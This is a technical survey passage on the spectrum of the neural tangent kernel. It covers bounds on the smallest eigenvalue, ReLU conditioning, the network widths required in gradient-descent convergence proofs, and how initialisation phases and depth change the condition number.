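The theorem assumes that the N inputs have a typical length of √d and are independent samples from one distribution with mean zero. The distribution must also satisfy Lipschitz concentration, which means that any function that changes by at most one unit when the input moves by one unit stays within a constant distance of its average, with exceptions as rare as those of a Gaussian variable. Gaussian inputs satisfy this, as do uniform samples from a suitably scaled sphere or hypercube. The entries of an input need not be independent.

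They double the kernel at each layer and do not divide the inputs by √d, so the diagonal entries of every feature kernel are the squared lengths of the inputs, which are about d, and those of every slope kernel are 1.

The proof starts from the unrolled recursion, in which each layer's term is an entrywise product of its feature kernel F and the slope kernels D above it. For two symmetric matrices P and Q without negative eigenvalues, Schur proved in 1911 that the entrywise product P ∘ Q satisfies

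λmin(P ∘ Q) ≥ λmin(P) · minᵢ Qᵢᵢ.

Since the diagonal entries of D are all 1, multiplying by D cannot lower the bound. The smallest eigenvalue of a sum is also at least the sum of the smallest eigenvalues, so

λmin(K) ≥ λmin(F⁽¹⁾) + λmin(F⁽²⁾) + … + λmin(F⁽ᴸ⁾).

No term is negative, so any one of them is a lower bound. When N exceeds d, F⁽¹⁾ gives only a bound of zero, because it is the matrix of inner products xᵢ·xⱼ and has rank at most d. Nguyen and colleagues therefore use F⁽²⁾, the feature kernel of the first hidden layer.

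Next they write ReLU as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a family of polynomials that are uncorrelated when their input is Gaussian. For two inputs u and v of length one and Gaussian weights w, this turns the feature kernel into a power series:

E[σ(w·u) σ(w·v)] = c₀ + c₁(u·v) + c₂(u·v)² + c₄(u·v)⁴ + …

The coefficients are squares, so none is negative. The first few nonzero ones are c₀ = 0.159, c₁ = 0.25, c₂ = 0.080, c₄ = 0.0066 and c₆ = 0.0020, and every odd coefficient after c₁ is zero. The constant c₀ is the 1/(2π) that produced the large eigenvalue above. Each power contributes a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, so the proof can keep a single even power r ≥ 2 and drop the rest.

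Raising the inner product xᵢ·xⱼ to the power r gives the inner product of two longer vectors, which list all products of r entries of xᵢ and of xⱼ respectively. For r = 2, the input (p, q) becomes (p², pq, qp, q²). The longer vectors have dʳ entries, so far more than d of them can be linearly independent.

What remains is to show that they are independent by a good margin. By the Gershgorin circle theorem, every eigenvalue of a matrix lies within some row's total of off-diagonal absolute values from that row's diagonal entry. Applied to the rth powers, this gives

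λmin ≥ minᵢ ‖xᵢ‖²ʳ − (N − 1) · max |xᵢ·xⱼ|ʳ,

where the maximum runs over all pairs of different inputs. The first term is of order dʳ. Lipschitz concentration keeps every |xᵢ·xⱼ| below d · N^(−1/(r − 0.5)) with high probability, so the second term is at most about dʳ · N^(−0.5/(r − 0.5)), which is small compared with the first. The difference is therefore of order dʳ. (The printed proof has order d at this line, an apparent slip that does not affect the theorem.) Rescaling the inputs to length one costs a factor of dʳ⁻¹, and the final lower bound is cᵣ times order d.

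The upper bound takes one line. The smallest eigenvalue cannot exceed the average eigenvalue, which is the trace of K divided by N. Each of the L layers contributes about d to every diagonal entry, so the average is about Ld. Together,

order d ≤ λmin ≤ L · order d,

and the constants do not hide any further dependence on L. Nguyen and colleagues checked the dependence on d with 50 random trials on three-layer networks, and λmin rose linearly as predicted. They also remark that the proof extends to residual networks, and they prove a version for finite networks with a single wide layer.

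The power r controls how many examples the theorem can handle. For the failure probability to vanish, N has to grow more slowly than d^((r − 0.5)/2). If N grows more slowly than d^0.75, r = 2 is enough. If N grows like d², the proof needs r = 6, and the constant in the bound is 40 times smaller than for r = 2. The theorem covers any polynomial growth of N in d, but not the case where the input dimension d is fixed and N keeps growing.

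### When inputs lie close together

Large real datasets usually contain some near-duplicates, which a concentrated distribution in high dimension almost never produces. Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar (2024), in *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data*, assume no distribution. Their bounds hold for any inputs of length one in at least three dimensions and depend on the data only through how close the closest inputs are. Let δ be the smallest distance from any input to another input x or to its mirror image −x, and let δ′ be the distance between the two closest inputs. For a sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU network, they proved that λmin is at least of order δ², up to a factor that is polynomial in d and logarithmic in 1/δ, and at most of order δ′.

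We can see where these bounds come from by looking at a single neuron. A neuron whose weights point in the direction u is active on the inputs in the hemisphere centred on u. If each example has an error, we can add up the errors inside the hemisphere, square the sum and average over all directions u. By the Schur bound, λmin is at least the smallest value this average can take when the squared errors sum to one.

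If two inputs at angle θ have errors of equal size and opposite sign, the errors cancel in every hemisphere that contains both inputs. They contribute only in the fraction θ/π of hemispheres that contain exactly one input, so the average is θ/(2π). At 10 degrees that is 0.028, a little below the exact λmin of 0.035.

With many inputs, an error pattern might cancel on more hemispheres. To rule this out, Karhadkar and colleagues expand the pattern in spherical harmonics, the analogue of sine waves on a sphere. The factor δ² arises because distinguishing inputs a distance δ apart takes high frequencies, which the hemisphere sum shrinks more than low ones. For a single isolated pair, the upper bound has the right order, since θ/(2π) is proportional to the distance. The theorem does not determine how much further a cluster of close inputs can lower λmin.

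For points spread uniformly over the sphere, we can turn these bounds into a rate. There are about N²/2 pairs, and the chance that a given pair is closer than δ is roughly proportional to δ^(d − 1). The closest pair is therefore at a distance of about N^(−2/(d − 1)), and λmin lies between about N^(−4/(d − 1)) and N^(−2/(d − 1)). Without constants and logarithms, 10,000 examples give:

| Input dimension | Lower bound on λmin | Upper bound on λmin |
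|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 |
| 11 | 0.025 | 0.16 |
| 101 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

In three dimensions, ten times more data lowers λmin by a factor of between 10 and 100, but in 101 dimensions it hardly changes λmin. Up to logarithmic factors, λmin stays constant if and only if d grows at least as fast as log N. This agrees with the theorem of Nguyen and colleagues, which assumes high-dimensional data, and shows why they needed an assumption of that kind.

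For deeper networks the bounds are looser. The lower bound becomes δ⁴, because the proof uses only the features of the first hidden layer, where close inputs are harder to tell apart. The upper bound is of order L and does not depend on the separation. Karhadkar and colleagues expect the true value to grow linearly with L as well.

### How ReLU separates close inputs

For a linear model and two inputs of length one separated by an angle θ, λmin is 1 − cos θ. This is about θ²/2 when θ is small, so halving θ divides λmin by about four. For the ReLU network, λmin is roughly proportional to θ at small angles, so halving θ only halves λmin.

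Liu and Hui (2023), in *ReLU soothes the NTK condition number and accelerates optimization*, express this through the angle between the parameter gradients at two inputs. In an infinitely wide linear network of any depth, this angle equals the angle θ between the inputs. The NTK matrix is then a multiple of the matrix of inner products xᵢ·xⱼ, so depth alone does not change κ. In a two-layer ReLU network that trains only its first layer, the cosine of the gradient angle is cos θ · (1 − θ/π). The factor 1 − θ/π is the share of neurons active on the first input that are also active on the second.

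| Angle between inputs | Angle between gradients, first layer trained | κ, linear | κ, ReLU, first layer trained | κ, ReLU, both layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 71° | 3 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 30° | 44° | 14 | 6.2 | 9.1 |
| 10° | 22° | 131 | 28 | 46 |
| 1° | 6° | 13,131 | 349 | 682 |

The closer the inputs, the more ReLU helps.

The improvement comes from training the weights below the activation. ReLU slightly reduces the angle between the features, from 10 degrees to 9.8, so the feature kernel alone is slightly worse conditioned than the linear model, and training both layers gives a larger κ than training only the first.

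Liu and Hui proved that, when only the first layer trains, the ReLU network has a larger λmin and a smaller κ than the linear model for any dataset. Most of this result follows directly from the Schur bound. With the doubled kernel, K is the entrywise product of the inner-product matrix and a slope kernel with ones on its diagonal. Multiplying entrywise by such a kernel cannot lower λmin or, by the corresponding upper bound, raise λmax. However, the two condition numbers can be equal, for example when the inputs are perpendicular and have equal length.

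For deeper networks, their proof covers only two examples separated by a small angle. *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks* gives a more general result for arbitrary non-linear activations under a certain normalisation.

Their experiments used networks of width 512 on synthetic data, three image datasets and one speech dataset, with five random initialisations each. The ReLU networks always had a smaller κ at initialisation than the corresponding linear ones. The comparison is one-sided on the synthetic set, which has 2,000 points in five dimensions, so the linear kernel has at least 1,995 zero eigenvalues and its exact κ is infinite. ReLU makes it possible to fit arbitrary labels on that set, which is a bigger change than faster training. The training runs compared ReLU networks of different depths, so they do not directly test whether ReLU networks train faster than linear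 ones. The published version, *Better NTK Conditioning* (Liu, Bi and colleagues, 2025), also reports wider gradient angles and better conditioning.

### The eigenvalues in between

The power series that Nguyen and colleagues use for λmin also shows the shape of the whole spectrum. For inputs of length one, the full kernel of the two-layer ReLU network with both layers trained is

0.159 + 0.5(x·x′) + 0.239(x·x′)² + 0.033(x·x′)⁴ + …,

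with coefficients that add up to 1. Take 10,000 random points on the sphere in 1,000 dimensions. Each power of x·x′ produces its own group of eigenvalues:

- The constant term gives one eigenvalue of about 1,600.
- The linear term has rank 1,000 and gives 1,000 eigenvalues, most of them between about 3 and 9.
- The higher powers are close to multiples of the identity matrix, because x·x′ is 1 on the diagonal and tiny elsewhere. They give the remaining 8,999 eigenvalues, all near 0.34.

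The condition number is above 5,000, compared with 1,894 for the same number of perpendicular inputs. Most of the difference comes from the linear term, which adds 0.5 to every eigenvalue when the inputs are perpendicular. When N is well above d, it raises only 1,000 of them, and the lowest level falls from 0.84 to 0.34. Once N is far above d²/2, the quadratic term no longer raises the smallest eigenvalues either, and the lowest level falls to about 0.10. For the same reason, the proof by Nguyen and colleagues has to use higher powers for larger training sets.

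In a fixed low dimension, the levels keep falling as N grows, and λmin has no positive limit. Liu and Hui cite work showing that the NTK's spectrum then resembles that of the Laplace kernel, e^(−c‖x − x′‖). Both kernels have a sharp peak at x = x′, which lets them distinguish very close inputs better than a smooth kernel.

For deep networks at critical initialisation, *MLPs at the EOC* gives a simpler approximation of the limiting kernel. It covers activation functions made of two straight lines that meet at zero, such as ReLU. Each kernel entry is close to the inverse of the cosine distance between the activations of its two inputs, and the approximation improves with depth.

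Random-matrix theory describes the share of eigenvalues in each range. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Fan and Wang, who obtain this distribution for deep networks by repeatedly applying the Marchenko-Pastur map, a rule based on the eigenvalue distribution of matrices with independent random entries. Benigni and Paquette derive it for two-layer networks when N grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Neither distribution determines κ, because a single eigenvalue is only one of N. λmin could be zero, or λmax could be thousands of times larger than the rest, without changing the limiting distribution.

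## How wide must a network be?

λmin is zero whenever a network has fewer trainable parameters than training examples, so counting parameters gives a minimum width for fitting arbitrary labels. The two-layer ReLU network that trains only its first layer has md trainable parameters, so it needs m ≥ N/d. For the 60,000 MNIST digits, each with 784 pixels, the minimum is 77 neurons. In a deeper network, two adjacent hidden layers of width m have m² weights between them, so a width of about √N, here 245, can be enough.

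Real networks fit their training data at sizes not far above this minimum. *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (Bombari, Amani and Mondelli, 2022) cites experiments in which about a million parameters were enough to fit random labels on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, and 24 million were enough for 1.2 million ImageNet images. Both come to about 20 parameters per example, far fewer than the first proofs that training converges required.

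### Why the kernel stays near its initial value

The early proof by Du and colleagues is the simplest to follow. It covers two-layer ReLU networks with fixed output weights, inputs of length one and bounded labels. Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting NTK matrix, which is positive if no two inputs are parallel. The proof first shows that random initialisation puts the empirical kernel close to its limit, then that training moves each weight too little to change the kernel much.

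For the initial kernel, recall that the entry for two inputs is their inner product times the share of neurons active on both. With m random neurons, this share differs from its expected value by roughly 1/√m, as the share of heads does in m coin tosses. By Hoeffding's inequality, all N² entries are within √(log(2N²/δ)/(2m)) of their limits with probability at least 1 − δ. If no entry of an N by N matrix changes by more than t, no eigenvalue changes by more than Nt. To keep the change below λ₀/4, it is therefore enough that

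m ≥ 8N² log(2N²/δ)/λ₀².

During training, the kernel changes only when a neuron switches on or off for some input. A neuron with weights w can switch on input x only if w moves by at least |w·x|. For a random Gaussian w, the chance that |w·x| is below R is at most 0.8R. Each kernel entry involves two inputs, so it changes by at most 1.6R on average, and the N² changes add up to at most 1.6N²R. This sum also limits how far any eigenvalue can move. Markov's inequality turns the average into a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ, at the cost of a factor 1/δ. So λmin stays above λ₀/2 as long as no neuron's weights move further than

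R = 0.16 δλ₀/N².

How far do they move? Each example pulls on a neuron with a force of at most its error divided by √m, so the neuron's speed is at most √N‖e‖/√m. While λmin is above λ₀/2, ‖e‖ decays at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t/2). Adding up the movement over all time gives a distance of at most

2√N ‖e(0)‖/(λ₀√m).

(The printed proof omits the factor 2, which affects only the constant.)

Du and colleagues use a proof by contradiction to avoid circular reasoning, because the kernel stays stable only if the weights move little, and the weights move little only if the kernel stays stable. If some neuron eventually moved a distance R, there would be a first time at which it did so. Until then the kernel would be stable, so the bound on how far neurons move would apply. If that bound is smaller than R, the neuron cannot have reached R.

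It remains to choose m so that the distance is below R, which requires m > 4N‖e(0)‖²/(λ₀²R²). The initial squared error is of order N/δ at most, and 1/R² is of order N⁴/(δ²λ₀²). The result is

m of order N⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³).

Four of the six powers of N come from the estimate of how many neurons switch. Two of the four powers of 1/λ₀ come from the smallness of R, and the other two from the time the errors take to decay.

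Limiting weight movement during training requires far more width than closeness at initialisation. Du and colleagues ran experiments on 1,000 random points in 1,000 dimensions, for which λ₀ is about 0.25. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the proof requires 16 million neurons for closeness at initialisation and 2.6 × 10²⁰ for stability during training. Among the networks they trained, wider ones converged faster over 100 steps, had a smaller share of neurons switch on or off, and moved their weights less. These trends agree with the proof, but the networks were of ordinary size, far narrower than it requires.

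Some of the excess comes from bounding the change in the matrix by adding up the changes in all N² entries, which is loose. If each entry changes by an amount of order R, the eigenvalues change by order NR at most, so R could be N times larger and the required width would fall to N⁴/λ₀⁴. Du and colleagues also expected sharper probability bounds to reduce the width.

The required width also grows as the initial weights get smaller. Arora and colleagues restate the theorem for initial weights with standard deviation s, and the required width gains a factor of 1/s². Smaller weights lie closer to the point where a neuron switches on or off, so they can move less before it switches.

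The same width is enough for gradient descent with finite steps, but the proof uses a step size η of order λ₀/N², which guarantees convergence in about N²/λ₀² steps. With a fixed kernel, η could be of order 1/N, because the trace of K is N/2 and so λmax is at most N/2. Convergence would then take at most about N/λ₀ steps.

*Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Martens and Grosse, 2019) reduces the argument to two conditions on the Jacobian. It must have full row rank at initialisation and change by less than a sixth of √λmin within a distance 3‖e(0)‖/√λmin of the starting point. The paper applies these conditions to natural gradient descent, which multiplies the errors by the inverse of K before each update so that all error patterns shrink at the same rate, whatever the condition number. But λmin still affects the required width, because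 fitting an error pattern with a small eigenvalue moves the parameters a long way under both ordinary and natural gradient descent.

### From N⁶ to N²

The early deep-network results date from 2018 and 2019, and their widths are now mainly of historical interest. Du, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, replaced ReLU by smooth activations such as softplus, log(1 + e^z). The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 when a neuron switches, while the slope of softplus changes at most in proportion to the movement of the weights. The proof therefore no longer has to count switching neurons. For a plain network with L layers, the required width is 2^(cL), for some constant c, times the largest of three terms:

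- N⁴/λ₀⁴, which keeps the kernel stable during training
- N² log(LN/δ)/λ₀², which puts it near its limit at initialisation
- N/δ, which keeps each layer's outputs at a normal size.

Here λ₀ belongs to the part of the kernel that comes from the last hidden layer's weights. The exponential factor arises because a small deviation in the first layer's kernel can grow by a constant factor at every layer. Du, Lee and colleagues think it may be avoidable in plain networks, and their theorem for residual networks has no such factor.

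Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, avoided the exponential factor for plain ReLU networks. They assumed inputs of length one, at least a distance δ apart, and proved convergence for a width polynomial in N, L and 1/δ. They bounded the product of many random layers as a whole and found that it grows no faster than √L, whereas multiplying the worst-case growth of each layer would give a bound exponential in L. They also showed that inputs a distance δ apart still have clearly separated features after many layers. From this they proved, without computing λmin, that the squared gradient norm near initialisation is at least a fixed multiple of the loss.

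Du, Lee and colleagues put the polynomial at N³⁰L³⁰, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues did not try to reduce it. Most of its size comes from a worst-case treatment of switching neurons. If the weights in each layer move by ω, the relative change in the kernel is at most of order ω^(1/3)L³. To halve this bound, ω must fall eightfold. Since ω shrinks like 1/√m, the width m must then grow 64-fold.

The two groups disagreed about whose result was stronger. Allen-Zhu and colleagues objected that Du, Lee and colleagues had shown only that λ₀ is positive, so 1/λ₀ could grow quickly with N or L. Du, Lee and colleagues replied that the settings were too different for a fair comparison. The objection matters when calculating an actual width. For two-layer ReLU networks and points spread over a sphere in three dimensions, the bounds of Karhadkar and colleagues put λmin between about 1/N² and 1/N. The factor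 1/λ₀⁴ then multiplies the width bound by between about N⁴ and N⁸.

In *Towards moderate overparameterization*, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019) returned to networks with one hidden layer and trained only its input weights. They used random-matrix bounds on the whole Jacobian instead of bounding the kernel entry by entry. For N random points on a sphere, with N between d and about d², they proved convergence for smooth activations once the number of trained parameters, md, exceeds a constant times N². For ReLU they needed a width m of order N⁴/d³. In both cases, training takes about (N/d) log(1/ε) steps to reduce the error to a fraction ε of its initial value.

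The whole weight matrix moves a distance of order √N, however wide the network is. Its initial Frobenius norm is about √(md), so when md is N², the relative movement is of order 1/√N.

In their experiments, gradient descent succeeded with far fewer parameters than the theory requires. They trained networks on 100 random points with random labels, varying both m and d up to 25, with ten runs for each pair. For both softplus and ReLU, training began to succeed almost exactly where the parameter count md passed N, and the boundary was even sharper with 200 points. For 100 points, the theorem for smooth activations requires 10,000 parameters, ignoring constant factors, while the largest network in the experiment had 625.

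### Fewer neurons than examples

A network of width about N, up to logarithms and a factor that depends on the data, can fit any labels on N training examples by training its output weights alone. That problem is convex, as Oymak and Soltanolkotabi point out, so a theorem that requires more than N neurons does not explain what training the inner layers adds. Practical networks usually have far fewer neurons per layer than training examples.

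Nguyen and colleagues got close to this width for deep ReLU networks. Their finite-width theorem needs only one wide layer, with about N log N · log(N/δ) neurons, at any position in the network. The input dimension and the widths of the earlier layers only have to exceed a small power of N, and the widths of the later layers a multiple of log N. The inputs have to satisfy the Lipschitz concentration condition from the infinite-width theorem. The older method, which estimates each entry of the kernel separately, needed about N⁴ neurons in every hidden layer with the estimates then available.

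As in the infinite-width proof, the Schur bound means we only need to show that the smallest eigenvalue of one layer's feature kernel is well above zero. For N examples and a layer of m neurons, this eigenvalue is positive only if the N by m feature matrix has rank N. That requires m ≥ N, so this method needs a layer with at least N neurons.

The theorem is about λmin at initialisation and does not show that training converges. For convergence, Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Nguyen and Mondelli for networks whose layers narrow after a wide layer of about N neurons.

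Bombari and colleagues needed fewer than N neurons because they used the gradients instead of the features. An example's gradient with respect to the weights between the last two hidden layers contains every product of a feature in the first of these layers and the output's derivative with respect to a neuron in the second. If both layers have 300 neurons, the gradient has 90,000 entries, so many more than 300 examples can have linearly independent gradients. Bombari and colleagues subtracted averages to remove the part that the examples share, then applied a random-matrix theorem for independent rows. They proved that λmin is of the order of the number of these weights, which corresponds to a positive constant in the NTK scaling of Jacot and colleagues.

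Their theorem assumes a smooth activation, concentrated inputs, and layers that each widen by at most a constant factor. It also requires the number of weights between the last two hidden layers to exceed N by more than a factor of (log N)⁸. If the widths are equal, this means about √N neurons per layer, up to logarithmic factors. For MNIST's 60,000 examples, (log N)⁸ is about 200 million. The theorem therefore settles how width scales with N, up to those factors, but does not guarantee that √N ≈ 245 neurons per layer are enough for MNIST.

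They also proved that gradient descent converges under the same condition on width, but only from an unusual initialisation. Each neuron in the last hidden layer has a copy with the opposite output weight, so the network's output starts at exactly zero. The initialisation also multiplies the variance of the output weights by d³N², which is about 10¹⁸ for a dataset the size of MNIST. With output weights this large, tiny changes in the earlier layers can fit the labels, so the Jacobian hardly changes, which the other proofs ensure through extra width.

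In their experiment, four-layer ReLU networks with standard initialisation could fit random targets only once the width reached the order of √N. The theorem does not cover this experiment because the networks' activation, initialisation and training method (the Adam optimiser) differ from those it assumes.

The table compares the results. "Concentrated" means that the inputs satisfy Lipschitz concentration. The last column uses N = 60,000 and d = 784 and omits constants, logarithms, depth and λ₀, so it shows only the scaling.

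| Result | Activation | Layers | Data | What it proves | Width | Scale for N = 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, 2018 | ReLU | 2 | No two inputs parallel | Training converges | N⁶/λ₀⁴ | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2018 | ReLU | Any number | Inputs at least δ apart | Training converges | About N³⁰L³⁰ | 10¹⁴³ |
| Du, Lee and colleagues, 2019 | Smooth | Any number | Non-degenerate | Training converges | 2^(cL) N⁴/λ₀⁴ | 10¹⁹ |
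| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2019 | Smooth | 2 | Random on a sphere | Training converges | N²/d | 5 million |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2019 | ReLU | 2 | Random on a sphere | Training converges | N⁴/d³ | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2021 | ReLU | Any fixed number | Concentrated | λmin > 0 at initialisation | N in one layer | 60,000 |
| Bombari and colleagues, 2022 | Smooth | Any fixed number | Concentrated | λmin > 0 at initialisation | √N | 245 |
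| Bombari and colleagues, 2022 | Smooth | Any fixed number | Concentrated | Training converges from a special initialisation | √N | 245 |

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly covered more kinds of network or improved the dependence on λ₀, rather than lowering the power of N further. Jentzen and Kröger (2026), in *Convergence rates for gradient descent*, extend the original two-layer theorem to networks with biases, several outputs and any piecewise linear activation except a single straight line. Because the networks have biases, the inputs only have to be distinct. A ReLU network without biases always outputs twice as much at 2x as at x, so it cannot fit arbitrary labels on parallel inputs. They require a width of order N⁷/λ₀⁵ when λ₀ is below 1, which is more than the 2018 theorem requires.

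*Checkable NTK Positivity and Finite-Width Gradient Descent for Scalar- and Vector-Valued PINNs* (2026) improves both steps of the proof. It concerns networks trained to satisfy differential equations, but the ideas are general. For the initial kernel, it bounds the smallest eigenvalue of the whole matrix instead of the error in each entry. In the two-layer ReLU network, this kind of bound lowers the required width from about N²/λ₀² to N/λ₀, up to logarithmic factors.

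For the training step, the proof bounds the change in the Jacobian J instead of the change in the kernel K. The eigenvalues of K are the squares of the singular values of J, so λmin stays above a fixed fraction of λ₀ if J changes by less than a fixed fraction of √λ₀. If we bound the change in K instead, a change in J can be multiplied by about √λmax, so J can change by only about λ₀/√λmax. Working with J therefore lets J change by √κ times as much. The required width scales as the inverse square of the allowed change, so it falls by a factor of about κ, and its dependence on λ₀ improves from 1/λ₀⁴ to 1/λ₀³.

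*Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) gives a similar bound on λmin for networks of fixed depth, at a width of about N/λ up to logarithmic factors, where λ depends on the data. Its proof uses only the last hidden layer's features, so it needs at least N neurons, like the theorem of Nguyen and colleagues. *Learning Provably Improves the Convergence of Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that a width of order Nd is enough to train a network that acts as an optimiser for other problems.

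*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) drops the requirement that the kernel stay nearly constant. Only one block near the output has to be wider than Nd, and the step size need not shrink as the width grows. But the theorem guarantees only that training ends near a stationary point, where the errors can still be large unless λmin stays well above zero.

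Classification can need much less width. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) contrasts the N⁶/λ₀⁴ width in the kernel proofs with a 2020 result by Ji and Telgarsky, which needs a width that grows only as a power of log N under the logistic loss. This does not contradict the parameter count, because a classifier only has to put each output on the correct side of a boundary, not match N arbitrary numbers as a perfect fit under the squared loss must.

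### Why these widths are not shown to be necessary

Every width in the table is sufficient for the theorem to hold. For a narrower network, the proof doesn't rule out a large change in the kernel. The kernel may still be stable, because the proof uses worst-case bounds at several steps. Even if the kernel changes, λmin can stay positive or rise, and gradient descent can still reach a perfect fit.

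The only lower bound on width in these papers comes from counting parameters, and it applies to fitting arbitrary labels. Labels with a simple pattern can need fewer parameters. Du and colleagues cite Soudry and Carmon's result that a two-layer ReLU network that meets this bound (md ≥ N) has zero training error at every local minimum where the loss is differentiable. This does not show that gradient descent reaches such a minimum, because the loss is not differentiable everywhere.

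The experiments with random data suggest that the count is close to the true threshold, at least when no two inputs are very similar. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi warn that other datasets may behave differently, and that nearly identical inputs with different labels could require many more parameters. For two-layer networks with smooth activations and random data, their theorem requires a width of at least order N²/d, while the count only rules out widths below N/d. At the size of MNIST, their theorem does not cover widths between 77 and about 5 million neurons, although their small-scale experiments succeeded near the bottom of the corresponding range.

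## How do initialisation scale and depth change the spectrum?

In a 100-layer network, a small change in the variance of the initial weights can change the condition number by orders of magnitude.

### The correlation map

Let σw² be the variance of the weights and β² that of the biases. The feature kernel then follows

F⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = σw² E[σ(u)σ(v)] + β²,

and the slope kernel D gains the same factor σw². When the two inputs are identical, F is the variance of the signal at a neuron. For tanh and similar bounded activations, it soon settles at a value q that depends on σw² and β² but not on the input. Xiao and colleagues scale the inputs so that the variance equals q from the start. For two different inputs, this leaves only their correlation c = F/q to follow from layer to layer:

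c⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = R(c⁽ˡ⁾), with R(c) = (σw² E[σ(u)σ(v)] + β²)/q.

Here u and v are Gaussian with variance q and correlation c. Identical inputs stay identical, so R(1) = 1. What happens to nearly identical inputs depends on the slope of R at that point. The derivative of a Gaussian average with respect to the covariance of u and v is the average of the product of the derivatives, so R′(c) = σw² E[σ′(u)σ′(v)], which is the slope kernel. At c = 1 it equals

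χ₁ = σw² E[σ′(u)²].

When 1 − c is small, each layer multiplies it by about χ₁. Backpropagation brings in the same number, because the squared length of the gradient changes by a factor of χ₁, on average, for each layer it passes back through. There are three cases, which physicists' vocabulary describes as phases:

- In the ordered phase, χ₁ is below 1. The correlation of any two inputs converges exponentially to 1, so a deep network gives almost the same output for every input. Gradients shrink exponentially on the way back.
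- At critical initialisation, χ₁ is exactly 1. The correlation usually still tends to 1, but 1 − c shrinks only like 1/L, and gradients neither grow nor shrink exponentially.
- In the chaotic phase, χ₁ is above 1. Even nearly identical inputs drift apart until their correlation reaches a value below 1 that is the same for all pairs. Gradients grow exponentially.

For tanh with a bias variance of 1, the critical weight variance is 3.44. *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling* (Matveev, Esser and colleagues, 2026) used this value, as well as weight variances of 1 for the ordered phase and 5 for the chaotic phase. For ReLU without biases, the critical weight variance is 2, which amounts to doubling the kernel at each layer.

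### What each phase does to the condition number

As a network gets deeper, the off-diagonal entries of K approach a common value b relative to the diagonal entries a. The earlier formula for such a matrix then applies: λmax = a + (N − 1)b, the other eigenvalues are a − b, and κ = 1 + Nb/(a − b). On the diagonal the slope kernel is χ₁, so the NTK recursion reduces to

a⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = q + χ₁ a⁽ˡ⁾.

In the ordered phase, a and b both converge to q/(1 − χ₁), and the gap between them closes exponentially. Layer l multiplies the gap from earlier layers by χ₁ and adds a term of order χ₁ˡ, because the inputs still differ by an amount of that order. After L layers, the gap is therefore a sum of L terms, each of order χ₁^L. Dividing λmax by this gap gives a condition number that grows like χ₁^(−L)/L.

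With χ₁ = 0.9, going from 50 to 100 layers multiplies κ by

0.9^(−50) × 50/100 ≈ 194/2 = 97.

If the slowest error pattern took 1,000 steps to remove at 50 layers, it would take about 97,000 at 100. The formula applies only at depths well beyond −1/log χ₁, which is 9.5 layers for χ₁ = 0.9 but about 100 for χ₁ = 0.99, so an ordered network near the critical point can be fairly deep before its conditioning collapses.

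At criticality, a grows to Lq. To find b, Xiao and colleagues expand the correlation map to second order, because the first-order term no longer shrinks 1 − c. For smooth activations, the slope kernel between two different inputs turns out to be about 1 − 2/l at layer l. The off-diagonal recursion becomes

b⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ ≈ q + (1 − 2/l) b⁽ˡ⁾,

and substituting b = sl gives s = q − 2s, so s = q/3. The off-diagonal entries end up at a third of the diagonal ones, whatever the inputs were. Hence λmax is (N + 2)Lq/3, the other eigenvalues are 2Lq/3, and κ tends to (N + 2)/2. For 1,000 examples that is 501.

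In the chaotic phase, a grows like χ₁^L while b stays finite, so K approaches a multiple of the identity matrix and κ tends to 1. This takes more depth when there are more examples, because κ − 1 is about Nb/a. For χ₁ = 1.1 and N = 1,000 examples, χ₁^L passes N only at about 72 layers.

| | Ordered | Critical | Chaotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| λmax | Tends to Nq/(1 − χ₁) | (N + 2)Lq/3 | Grows like χ₁^L |
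| Other eigenvalues | Shrink like Lχ₁^L | 2Lq/3 | Grow like χ₁^L |
| κ | Grows like χ₁^(−L)/L | Tends to (N + 2)/2 | Tends to 1 |
| Largest stable step size | Roughly constant | Shrinks like 1/L | Shrinks like χ₁^(−L) |

Xiao and colleagues checked these limits by computing the exact infinite-width kernel for 12 or 20 random inputs, with the error function as activation, and found close agreement. Their κ is λmax divided by a typical eigenvalue from the rest of the spectrum instead of by λmin. This makes no difference in the critical and chaotic limits, because all the other eigenvalues become equal. But at moderate depth, two inputs that are close together can keep λmin far below the typical value.

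Averaging a convolutional network's last layer over all pixels multiplies κ by about the number of pixels, both in the ordered phase and at criticality. For 12 inputs of 6 by 6 pixels, the limit of κ at criticality rises from 7 to 217. Without this averaging, a deep convolutional network has nearly the same κ as a fully connected one.

Dropout sets a random share of neurons to zero during training. Applying it to the last hidden layer raises the diagonal entries of the kernel but not the off-diagonal ones, which keeps κ finite in the ordered phase. The limit can still be very large, since with 5% of neurons dropped, the formula of Xiao and colleagues gives a value above 19N, or above 19,000 for 1,000 examples.

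### Critical ReLU networks

ReLU has a kink at zero, which changes the expansion near c = 1 so that 1 − c shrinks like 1/L² instead of 1/L. The slope kernel is about 1 − 3/l. The same substitution gives off-diagonal entries that are a quarter of the diagonal ones, and κ tends to (N + 3)/3.

For two examples the limit is 5/3, however close the inputs are, as long as they are not parallel. Iterating the recursion for two inputs 10 degrees apart shows how quickly κ gets there:

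| Layers | κ, all layers trained | κ, only the last layer trained |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46 | 136 |
| 10 | 8.6 | 179 |
| 100 | 2.2 | About 1,100 |
| Limit | 1.67 | Infinite |

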